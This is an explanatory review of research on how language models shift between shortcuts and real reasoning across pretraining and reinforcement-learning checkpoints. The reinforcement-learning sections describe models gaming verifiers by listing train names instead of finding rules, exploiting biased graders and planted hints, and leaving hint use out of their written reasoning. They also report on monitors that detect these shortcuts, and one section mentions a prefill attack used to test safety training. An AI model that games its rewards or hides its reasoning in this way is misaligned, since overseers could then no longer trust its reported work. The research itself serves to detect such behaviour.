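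It is also unclear which step failed for the outsiders. Their friends and enemies were all outsiders too, so neither the first person nor the bridge entity had appeared in a combined fact. Ye and colleagues' experiments with artificial facts suggest that the second step failed, because their model could use an isolated fact in the first step but not in the second.

The 13 successes in OLMo 7B don't contradict Karmim and colleagues' conclusion. Yang and colleagues made sure that the first entity and the answer never appeared together, but the same people, universities and years could still have appeared in other combined facts.

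Models in pretraining can struggle with two-step questions even when the prompt contains every fact they need. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave the birth years of three people and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The model had to follow one of these links and give the right year. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. If a checkpoint of similar size and training scores high on a two-step benchmark, that is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, although newer training data may teach the skill sooner.

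## Sudden swings in OLMo 3 and Apertus, and the simpler explanations

The studies of arithmetic and country sizes could detect slow changes, but they could have missed a quick change that reversed before the next checkpoint. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested OLMo 3 at much shorter intervals. They report that models repeatedly switched between following a shallow pattern and doing the intended task, even after trillions of tokens, which they call mode-hopping.

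The main experiments used OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The prompting tests were repeated on Apertus, another family of open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All the checkpoints came from general pretraining, where the text arrives in random order, so a planned change in the training data can't explain a difference between neighbouring checkpoints.

### Six tests with a tempting answer

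Most of the tests consist entirely of conflict items for some shallow pattern.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Question | Tempting answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped Answer | Film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise counts as "negative" | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive Answer | Equations whose solution is always 83 | −25 = −41 + *a* | 83 | 16 |
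| Successive Answer | Sums whose answers run from 1 to 32 in order | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Truthy Answer | Claims that are obviously true or obviously false | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | False | True |
| Intuitive Answer | None | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop Persona QA | About 90 facts about an unnamed person, such as a dog called Blondi | What is your doctor's name? | None set | Theo Morell (Hitler's doctor) |

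The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from a psychological test of whether people check their first intuition. Subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 gives the intuitive answer of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Wen and colleagues made 200 versions of this puzzle, and of two similar ones, by changing the objects and numbers.

In every test except the persona test, a model gets an item right if it assigns a higher probability to the intended answer than to the tempting one. A model with no preference would score about 50%. For the persona test, the researchers instead sampled 200 replies to each of five questions per person and marked them.

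### From 81% to zero and back

On the sums that count upwards (Wen and colleagues' "answer+1" test), OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Guessing would get about half of the 494 items right, so random errors can't explain the zero. At the middle checkpoint, the model picked the next number in the sequence every time.

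The persona test is the closest of the six to a two-step factual question, because the model has to infer the person's identity (the bridge entity) from scattered facts before it can recall another fact about them. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B correctly named Hitler about 90% of the time. On questions that needed a further fact about him, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints, so the model could usually identify the person even when it failed to use that identity. But with only five questions per person, a change on one question can move the score by 20 points or more, so a swing of this size may come from just three or four questions.

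Smaller models mostly switched less because they rarely gave the intended answer. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% on a letter-counting version of the Repetitive Answer test throughout pretraining. It also kept giving the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, whereas the 32-billion-parameter model began to alternate between the intuitive and intended answers after enough training.

The swings also affected what a checkpoint learned from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on code with security flaws, a kind of training that can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The same code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. A safety evaluator who tested only one checkpoint could easily misjudge how dangerous the data is.

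Meanwhile, accuracy stayed stable on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues report steady scores of 80% to 100% on the sentiment and topic datasets with their ordinary labels. Scores on the same texts swung when the labels were flipped, so a team that tracked only the ordinary scores would have had no warning of the swings.

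The researchers report the same pattern in Apertus on every prompting test, again with stable scores on the common datasets. But Apertus has only about 40 public checkpoints, compared with hundreds for OLMo 3. These are enough to confirm that scores rise and fall, but less useful for judging how suddenly, because a drop and recovery as brief as the one on the sums could happen between two checkpoints.

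### Noise, metrics and optimisation

Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the swings. Scores on common datasets stayed stable, which is evidence against general evaluation noise. The researchers also drew the examples in each prompt four times and averaged the results, so a poor choice of examples is unlikely to have caused the swings.

All-or-nothing scoring could also create the jumps. If the intended answer's probability drops from 51% to 49% and the tempting answer's rises from 49% to 51%, the model goes from right to wrong although hardly anything has changed. The researchers therefore also plotted the difference between the two probabilities, which would barely move in this case, and the swings still appeared.

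They then considered whether large training steps could make the weights bounce around a good solution without settling, which might make the test scores bounce too. To test this, they trained an OLMo3-32B checkpoint for one more step on random pretraining text. The answer probabilities hardly changed, even with a learning rate of 0.01, which is very high for a model of this size. This rules out sudden swings from one step to the next, but thousands of steps separate two saved checkpoints, and many tiny changes in the same direction could add up.

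If the weights bounce around one solution over a longer timescale, averaging the weights of several checkpoints should cancel much of the movement. When Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, the swings became smaller but did not disappear. They ran this check only on the Successive Answer test.

### Which reading of the prompt wins

The experiments make a good case that the swings are real, but it is less clear that the models keep losing and regaining an ability to reason. The prompts are designed to encourage a shortcut. In the arithmetic test, two rules fit all 32 examples: "do the subtraction" and "add one to the previous answer". The rules give different answers to the next problem, and the model has to predict which rule will hold. A person would trust the arithmetic, but a pretrained model has learned to continue text, and 32 answers that go up by one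 each time are strong evidence that the pattern will continue.

A small change could then have a large effect. Suppose the model treats each example as separate evidence about which rule will hold. Between two checkpoints, each example comes to favour the counting rule slightly more, multiplying the odds by 1.09. Over 32 examples, the odds shift by a factor of 1.09³², or about 16, which is enough to reduce the intended answer's share of the probability from 80% to 20%. Because every item has the same kind of prompt, nearly all of them would change at once, even if the model could still subtract as well as before.

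The probability plots don't exclude this, because the probabilities do swing in the example. The common datasets suggest that general ability was intact, but they don't include the same subtractions in a neutral prompt. A more direct check would be to shuffle the 32 examples so that their answers no longer count upwards. If the model then got 68 − 62 right at 2.19 trillion tokens, that would mean it had changed how it interpreted the prompt, not lost the skill.

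The tests also require opposite behavior. On Flipped Answer, a model has to follow the examples even though their labels contradict the ordinary meaning of the words, while on Successive Answer it has to ignore a pattern in the examples and give the true answer. A checkpoint that relied more on patterns in its prompt could improve on Flipped Answer and get worse on Successive Answer without becoming a better or worse reasoner overall.

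This objection is weaker for the Intuitive Answer test, which has no examples to misread. "Total minus difference" is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, and the correct procedure then divides the result by two. The swings on these puzzles are therefore better evidence that a model alternates between a heuristic and a procedure, though they cover only three puzzle templates.

If a checkpoint had a general tendency to reason or to match patterns, its scores on different datasets should rise and fall together. The correlations were usually low. The correlation was 0.43 between SST-2 and IMDB, two collections of film reviews with flipped labels, and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic datasets. Paraphrased versions of the same dataset correlated strongly, which suggests that the switches depend on particular cues in the text. Correlations were higher in larger models, so a general mode may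 fit those better, but the data for the models tested so far don't show behavior as unified as the word "mode" implies.

Wen and colleagues attribute the swings to competition for capacity. In their account, a model of limited size has both mechanisms that generalise and shallow ones it learned early, and the text in each stretch of training may determine which prevail. In May they described the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The September abstract omits that phrase, which is sensible because the tests measure behaviour and don't identify the circuits.

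One experiment supports the part of the account about data. The researchers identified which stretches of pretraining text had moved OLMo3-32B towards or away from the counting pattern, then continued training a checkpoint on text selected to push it one way or the other. The model moved steadily in the intended direction, while a copy trained on random text kept swinging. This shows that the choice of text can control the result on one test, but not that the mechanisms compete for space. The swings in ordinary training are still puzzling, because two random samples of 20 billion tokens from the same shuffled text should be very similar. They would make sense if the model was already close to the tipping point.

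The evidence on model size is mixed too. Larger models gave the intended answer more often than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens, but they had no advantage at equal training computation. A model with 32 billion parameters needs more than four times as much computation per token as one with 7 billion, so the advantage at equal tokens may come from greater capacity, more training computation, or both.

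Simplicity bias does not predict the switches either. Wen and colleagues used several measures of how complex a model's internal solution is, and for each one they picked the layer where it correlated best with success. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but a random measure reached 0.4 when they picked its best layer the same way. Successful checkpoints could be simple or complex by these measures.

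### Choosing a checkpoint by these tests

The tests would be more useful if they predicted how well a checkpoint performs after post-training. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. They trained both on worked mathematics solutions and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

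They also gave both checkpoints a more general post-training with 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety. They then attacked the models by supplying the opening words of a harmful reply for them to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% on resistance to this attack, and the later one scored 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than other nearby checkpoints and the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training.

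This result is interesting, but a handful of checkpoints can't establish that scores on the six tests predict reasoning after post-training. GPQA questions have four options, so 29.8% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The low correlations between datasets also mean that many checkpoints would have no clear overall rank.

A rival explanation for why an earlier checkpoint might beat the final one is that long pretraining can make a model harder to improve. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that a one-billion-parameter OLMo model did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. This could help explain the weaker results at the end of OLMo 3's training. It is less convincing for the gap between 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, because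 that is an increase of only 9%, compared with 30% in that study.

### An unfinished learning-rate schedule

Checkpoint scores can also plateau, jump or fall for reasons unrelated to heuristics. The OLMo 3 team warns about a common one, the learning rate. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which lets the weights settle, and a checkpoint from the middle hasn't gone through this final phase.

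*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with one-billion-parameter models. It compared models trained on a complete schedule of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. All the models had the same short fine-tuning before the mathematics test. The MATH columns give the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers was right.

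| Pretraining | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | MATH, level 1 | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The multiple-choice scores hardly differ, but on the harder test the 40-billion-token checkpoint scores about half as high as the complete model. Comparing the two checkpoints suggests that mathematics got worse between 20 and 40 billion tokens, while the complete runs show almost no change. These models solved under 4% of mathematics problems on a single attempt, so the exact ratios mean little, but the direction was the same in every comparison.

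The opposite mistake is possible when the learning rate falls. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose scores rose gradually until its developers began lowering the rate after about 10 trillion tokens. Scores then increased sharply, especially on GSM8K and a set of hard reasoning tasks with written steps. On a graph, this would look much like a small model dropping a heuristic and learning the procedure. But the developers had seen similar jumps earlier, each time they branched off a copy of their 8-billion-parameter model and lowered its rate, so the timing of the jumps followed the learning-rate schedule. The jumps could still involve a change of method.

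### The opening words of an answer

A model can also fail because it begins its answer badly. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave OLMo 3 7B problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark. The model got 42% right on its own and 78% right when they started each answer with the same two tokens (a full stop followed by two line breaks, then the word "Okay"). They did not change the weights, and the two tokens contain no information about the problem.

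The effect comes from the training data. In OLMo 3's mid-training text, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples, so starting with that word leads the model to write in their style. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training dataset and training the model again. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text.

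Without help, the model chose the useful opening about 14% of the time. If accuracy with that opening is always 78%, an overall score of 42% implies about 36% for all other openings:

0.14 × 78% + 0.86 × 36% ≈ 42%

A checkpoint that used the opening in half of its answers would score 57% even if its mathematics had not improved. A drop between checkpoints may likewise mean only that the model starts its answers differently. Wen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, except in their persona test, where the model writes its own replies.

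Format can also hide progress. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the model's average benchmark score stayed near 61. The developers also fine-tuned a copy of each checkpoint on a small set of mathematics, science, code and instruction examples, and tested it on a different group of benchmarks. The fine-tuned copies' scores rose from 65.3 to 66.8 over the same period. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens they rose from 70.5 to 72.9, while the ordinary average again changed little.

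A model's scores can therefore plateau while it is still gaining something that a little fine-tuning can bring out. Checkpoints also ranked differently before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two rankings (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was 0.80 for 13 checkpoints from the first stage of training and 0.44 for ten later ones. One checkpoint rose from sixth in its group to first after fine-tuning. The developers did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

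They also found that the best prompt format for a coding benchmark changed during training, so they test every available format and keep the highest score. This corrects for a format that suits one checkpoint and not another, but it also inflates scores by selecting for luck. If three formats are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 2 points, the highest will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

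### Neighbouring checkpoints

Large swings also occur on ordinary tests that don't set a trap. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, compared pairs of models, one of which had first trained briefly on artificial sequences of brackets. They used a grammar test called BLiMP, in which the model has to give the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability. The bracket-trained model's lead in one pair of 3-billion-parameter models changed as follows:

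| Training tokens | Lead on BLiMP | Lead on the average of ten other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| 42 billion | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| 63 billion | −2.2 | +0.7 |
| 84 billion | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| 100 billion | −15.5 | +1.6 |

The brackets seem to help with grammar at 42 billion tokens but to do serious harm at 100 billion, even though the average of the other benchmarks is at its best there. Because neither checkpoint alone is a sound basis for a conclusion, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the models in their main experiments every 1,000 steps and averaged over the second half of training. They call a gain stable only if its average is larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints.

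These results complicate Wen and colleagues' contrast between stable benchmarks and unstable tests of generalisation. BLiMP is a common benchmark and scores models by comparing probabilities, yet its scores were unstable here. Their ten datasets may be unusually steady, in which case instability alone would be weaker evidence of a switch to shallow patterns. Their result on the sums is harder to dismiss, because the score fell to zero, which shows that the model consistently preferred one particular wrong answer.

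### Averaging checkpoints and selecting benchmarks

Developers have several ways to make checkpoint scores steadier. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, distinguishes instability in the weights from instability in the measurement. The Ling team deals with instability in the weights by averaging recent checkpoints. This has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate, as a small example shows. Suppose training starts from weights θ and makes two updates, first subtracting *g*₁ and then *g*₂. The average of the three sets of weights is

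[θ + (θ − *g*₁) + (θ − *g*₁ − *g*₂)] / 3 = θ − ⅔*g*₁ − ⅓*g*₂

The later update gets less weight, as it would with a falling learning rate. The match is not exact, because a lower rate would also have changed the updates themselves. The team found that averaging worked better than lowering the rate, by one to two points on average, and built each final Ling 2.0 model from 32 checkpoints.

The comparison also helps in judging mode-hopping. Swings remained after Wen and colleagues merged five checkpoints. If averaging can substitute for the end of the learning-rate schedule, this is evidence that the unfinished schedule was not the only cause of the swings. A stronger test would be to merge more checkpoints, or to lower the learning rate from each of the three checkpoints around 2.19 trillion tokens.

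To reduce measurement noise, the Ling team uses Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. It gives smoother curves but is a poor way to detect heuristics. A model that follows a wrong heuristic 90% of the time and the correct procedure 10% of the time would have a Pass@16 of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

The team also follows only benchmarks whose scores are stable during training and agree with results after post-training. It measures agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two rankings order each pair of models. If two rankings of five models agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two, the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. For benchmarks that fail, the team tries a simpler format, such as filling in a blank, or adds examples and light instructions to the prompt.

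Like the forecasts from small models, this selection can work well without revealing a heuristic that the model uses both before and after post-training. It would probably exclude the sums test because the scores jump around, even if the jumps reflect a real change in the model's method. A team that wants to detect such changes would have to keep some unstable tests and track them separately.

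## Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

Training on worked solutions gives a model credit for each correct step, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually rewards only the final answer. Two solutions that reach the right answer get the same reward, even if one relies on a heuristic.

### What an answer-only reward favours

Much of the research on this uses an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution gets an "advantage" of

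(*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to an apple problem on which adding up all the numbers happens to give the right answer. Four solutions use this heuristic and are right. The other four follow the correct procedure, but two make an error and get the wrong answer. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the average advantage is 0.58 for the heuristic and −0.58 for the procedure. On a conflict item, the heuristic is wrong all four times, and the two averages swap. If four in five training problems are agreement items, training at first pushes the model towards the heuristic.

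In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of numbers such as 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 and asked for the longest rising sequence, allowing it to skip numbers. In this list, that is 335, 452, 606, so the length is 3. When they rewarded only the length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Over 256 attempts, its most common length was correct for 58% of test problems, but its most common sequence was correct for only about 8%.

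Simple features of each list also predicted 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers, and none of the variation in the original model's. This is weaker evidence of a heuristic than the wrong sequences are, because some of the features come from an algorithm that solves the problem exactly, and models rewarded for the full sequence were even more predictable.

An answer-only reward doesn't always have this effect. On a scheduling task, the same reward raised the share of exactly right schedules from 0.4% to 34%, again measured on the most common of 256 attempts.

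### Early answers in Countdown

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, given 467, 55 and 524, it can reach 936 with 467 + 524 − 55. The model received a reward of 1 for a valid expression that hit the target and 0 for anything else.

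Some checkpoints from these runs gave only an equation, with no written reasoning. To see what reasoning such a checkpoint would produce, the researchers instructed it to verbalise its thinking. They compared it on 100 problems with a normally trained model that still wrote out its steps.

Gai and colleagues measured confidence by cutting each solution off at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and telling the model to answer immediately. On most tasks, confidence at each point is the share of sampled answers that match the model's own final answer, but on Countdown it is the share that match the correct answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and position in the solution, which is close to 1 if confidence rises steadily and around 0 if it starts high and stays there. They call a solution "prematurely confident" if the correlation is below a threshold, usually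 0.4.

| | Checkpoint made to write its reasoning | Model that normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% | 98% |
| Reasoning flaws in 100 solutions | 169 | 2 |
| Solutions with a correlation above 0.4 | 45% | 76% |
| Average correlation | 0.11 | 0.62 |

In one of the forced solutions, the checkpoint had to make 4 from four 1s. It wrote 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 in its reasoning, then gave an incorrect expression containing a 0.

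The flaw count partly repeats the accuracy figures. A language model (o3-mini) checked each statement for flaws, but a program also flagged every final expression that missed the target or used the wrong numbers. These automatic flags could account for both of the normal model's flaws and about 41 of the other model's 169. The confidence measure has a similar problem, because a solution that never comes near the correct answer also has flat confidence, at zero. Some of the "prematurely confident" solutions may therefore just be failed attempts.

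Gai and colleagues therefore also compared only correct solutions, from a checkpoint that still produced long solutions. At a threshold of 0.5, 13.3% of the prematurely confident solutions contained a flaw, compared with 6.2% of the others. But only 17 of the 100 solutions were not prematurely confident before this filtering, so the 6.2% must be one flawed solution out of 16. Their tests of finished models on four question-answering benchmarks give firmer support for the link between early confidence and flaws.

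Their retraining experiment is more informative. They measured confidence at six points in each solution, multiplied the six values by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and added the results to get a penalty. If confidence stays at 100%, the penalty is zero. If it rises evenly from 0% to 100%, the penalty is −0.70, which works as a bonus. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 19.1% with the ordinary reward to 61.1% with the penalty. On easier ones, it rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

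Part of the gain could have come from wrong solutions that earned credit for getting close to the answer. When the researchers applied the penalty only to correct solutions, accuracy on the hard problems still rose by 24 points. This is surprisingly large, because they scaled the penalty down by a factor of 100 for these problems. A steady rise in confidence therefore earned a bonus of only 0.007, compared with advantages of 0.58 or more in the apple example. The runs would be worth repeating with other random seeds.

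Gai and colleagues suggest that ordinary training fails on hard problems because the model rarely writes a solution in which confidence builds up, so the reward has little to reinforce. Consistent with this, the model trained in the ordinary way solved 24% of the hard problems even with 128 attempts at each, compared with 81% for the retrained model.

### Taking the shortcut away

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used shortcuts that they could remove. By their definition, a solution is shortcut reasoning if it passes only while a hint in the question or a loophole in the grading is present. They created three settings:

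- **Explicit hint:** the prompt states the answer and attributes it to an authority.
- **Implicit hint:** the training questions contain an unannounced pattern that gives away the answer, and the model learns to use it.
- **Reward bias:** the questions are normal, but the grader also accepts a certain class of wrong answers.

For the two kinds of hint, they asked the question again without the hint. For reward bias, they marked the same answer with a correct grader.

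They then tested whether early commitment could identify the shortcut solutions. After each step of a solution, they made the model start its final answer and measured the entropy of its prediction for the next token. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. With two possible tokens, it is 1 bit if they are equally likely and about 0.08 bits if one has a 99% chance. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, which matters for reward bias because the model may be committing to a wrong one.

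The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut solution shows more early commitment than a randomly chosen faithful one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

| Setting | Mathematics | Predicting what code does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Implicit hint | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Reward bias | 0.90–0.93 | 0.77 |

Reading the solutions worked less well than measuring early commitment. On mathematics, a GPT-4o monitor that judged the text had an F1 score of 0.60 to 0.64, while early commitment scored 0.73 to 0.91. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Asking the model how confident it was worked badly in most settings, and it often reported *less* confidence in its shortcut solutions.

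Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on successive checkpoints from the implicit-hint runs. Detection was hardest when the model had begun to use the shortcut but did not yet rely on it fully. This is also when a warning would be most useful to someone monitoring a training run.

The labels are also somewhat noisy in the two hint settings. If a model ignores the hint and solves a problem half the time, a correct solution with the hint present still has a 50% chance of being labeled a shortcut, because the model may fail without the hint. Reward bias avoids this because the answer itself doesn't change.

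Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model more dependent on hints. In a small case study published on LessWrong, Dhoot planted wrong answers as hints in prompts given to OLMo 3 at four stages of training. The model followed them most often after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and least often after reinforcement learning. But when the final model followed a hint, it left this out of its written reasoning about as often as it had just before reinforcement learning.

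### Changing course halfway through

If later reasoning is useful, a model should sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this at 20 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one every 50 steps from the start of reinforcement learning to step 950. The model worked on cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems and sliding-block puzzles. They used GPT-4o to look for solutions in which Qwen abandoned one approach for another, often after a word such as "wait".

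Changes of this kind occurred in 7.6% of 723,200 solutions. Accuracy was 2.57% with a change and 16.44% without one. The overall comparison is misleading, however, because about 83% of the changes occurred in the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. The separate results are more useful:

| Task | Solutions with a change | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
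| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Sliding blocks | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models may also change course more often on difficult problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared solutions to the same problem, mathematics solutions in which the model changed course were about 8 percentage points less likely to succeed, and the advantage of changing course in crosswords was no longer distinguishable from chance. This comparison still doesn't prove that changing course does harm, since a model is more likely to change course when an attempt is already going wrong.

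The researchers found no point late in training when these changes began to help. But the model's mathematics score rose only from 31% to 35% over the run, so there was little improvement that better self-correction could have explained.

Telling the model to reconsider its answers on a second pass raised its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected about 51,000 wrong answers but turned 23,500 right answers wrong. The model could therefore often improve on its first answer, although it seldom corrected itself without prompting.

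### Answers worked out without writing

A model may also settle on an answer early because it has already worked it out in its internal activations. The written solution is then unnecessary, but the method may be sound. The apple problem is simple enough that a capable model could do both additions before writing anything. Its confidence would be high from the start, as it would be for a model that had simply added up all the numbers.

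In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed when they cut the reasoning short. On 19 tasks, the written reasoning influenced the answer less after training than before. The researchers then trained separate models to answer these kinds of tasks without writing out reasoning first. Where the written reasoning had little influence and was too vague for another model to follow, answering directly did about as well, with an average difference of 5 points. On the other tasks, writing out the reasoning first gave an advantage of 18 points.

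Early commitment to an answer can show that a model isn't using its written steps, but not whether the hidden computation is a heuristic or a procedure. Yu and colleagues also found that written reasoning became more important on Countdown during training, so the loss of reasoning that Gai and colleagues observed in some checkpoints is not inevitable on this task.

Zhang and colleagues address the objection most directly by removing the hint, since a model that had worked out the answer itself should still get it right. Their approach is limited because they planted the shortcuts. An experimenter can't remove the add-everything rule from an apple problem in the same way, because the rule uses the same numbers as the correct procedure.

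Gai and colleagues' forced explanations can't show whether the early answers came from a reliable hidden procedure, because a checkpoint might solve a problem well without writing out its reasoning and still explain the solution badly. Their retraining result is better evidence against such a procedure. If one had produced the early answers on hard problems, discouraging those answers should not have tripled the accuracy. Yu and colleagues found something similar on eight tasks where written reasoning had little influence. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% with reinforcement learning alone, but reached 50% to 63% when the model was first trained on enough worked solutions. In both cases the hidden method was poor overall, though it may still have been sound on the problems the model got right.

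D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro didn't measure early commitment, and a model with a sound hidden method would also be unlikely to change its answer. The gain from prompting shows only that the model could have done better on many of its first answers.

### The same problem with new names

Another approach is to check whether the model's answer still holds when the problem is restated, regardless of how the model reached it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles in which some trains go east and others west. The model has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary grader checks whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing individual trains instead of finding a rule.

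The researchers use another grader to apply the same answer to a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of the old names doesn't. The objection about hidden computation doesn't apply here, because a list of names isn't a rule, however the model arrived at it.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo 3 7B for about 500 steps, one with each grader, and scored both copies with both graders. In the copy trained with the ordinary grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The rewarded score then kept climbing, which hid a plateau in the score on renamed puzzles, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained with the stricter grader, the gap stayed close to zero. Since the runs differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that the reward caused the heuristic.

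The effect was much smaller in released models of the same family. OLMo 3 32B produced no answers of this kind in 1,000 puzzles, and OLMo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, produced 13. On the same puzzles, the share of real rules fell from 45% for OLMo 3 to 38.5% for OLMo 3.1. All these results come from one type of puzzle, and the training experiment used only a 7-billion-parameter model.

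Testing with new names would not expose every failure to generalise. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to derive solutions to one kind of string equation. On unfamiliar kinds, it went back to trying possibilities one by one, which didn't work well. Training it on the original kind and a related kind together restored the better method.

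### Higher scores from the same method

Reinforcement learning can also raise a score without teaching a heuristic or improving the reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares 20 released models with their versions from just before reinforcement learning. On physics and mathematics problems, most of the gain came from finishing within the token limit and from more reliably solving problems that the earlier version could already solve sometimes. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any test set.

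In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found a similar pattern across 13 reinforcement-learning checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 94.5% of problems at the start and 96.9% at the end, a difference of about three problems out of 128.

The researchers also planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's activations. The probes did about equally well at every checkpoint, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of error. Another probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (0.93 for two types of error), but hardly at all during the reasoning steps. This suggests that training mainly changed how the model chose its answer. The study covers only one small model and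 one kind of arithmetic.

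## Audits of correct answers from finished models

Reading the solutions behind correct answers is one direct way to estimate how much shortcuts inflate a score. The most thorough audits of this kind cover finished models on hard science and mathematics problems. They show how large the distortion can be at the end of training, but they include no data on intermediate checkpoints, so they don't show whether it is larger or smaller earlier.

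### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, define solution hacking as reaching the correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning a problem is meant to test. They ask three questions about a solution:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- Does it bypass the skill that the problem tests? A method can differ from the official solution and still use that skill.
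- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt from its thallium content, 81% by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, found that it fitted, and stopped without checking the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). The answer was right, but if two salts had fitted, the model would have given whichever it recalled first. Ren and colleagues count the solution to a similar problem as clean. That solution also involved testing a compound, but only after deriving an equation from the data, which was then used to rule out the other candidates.

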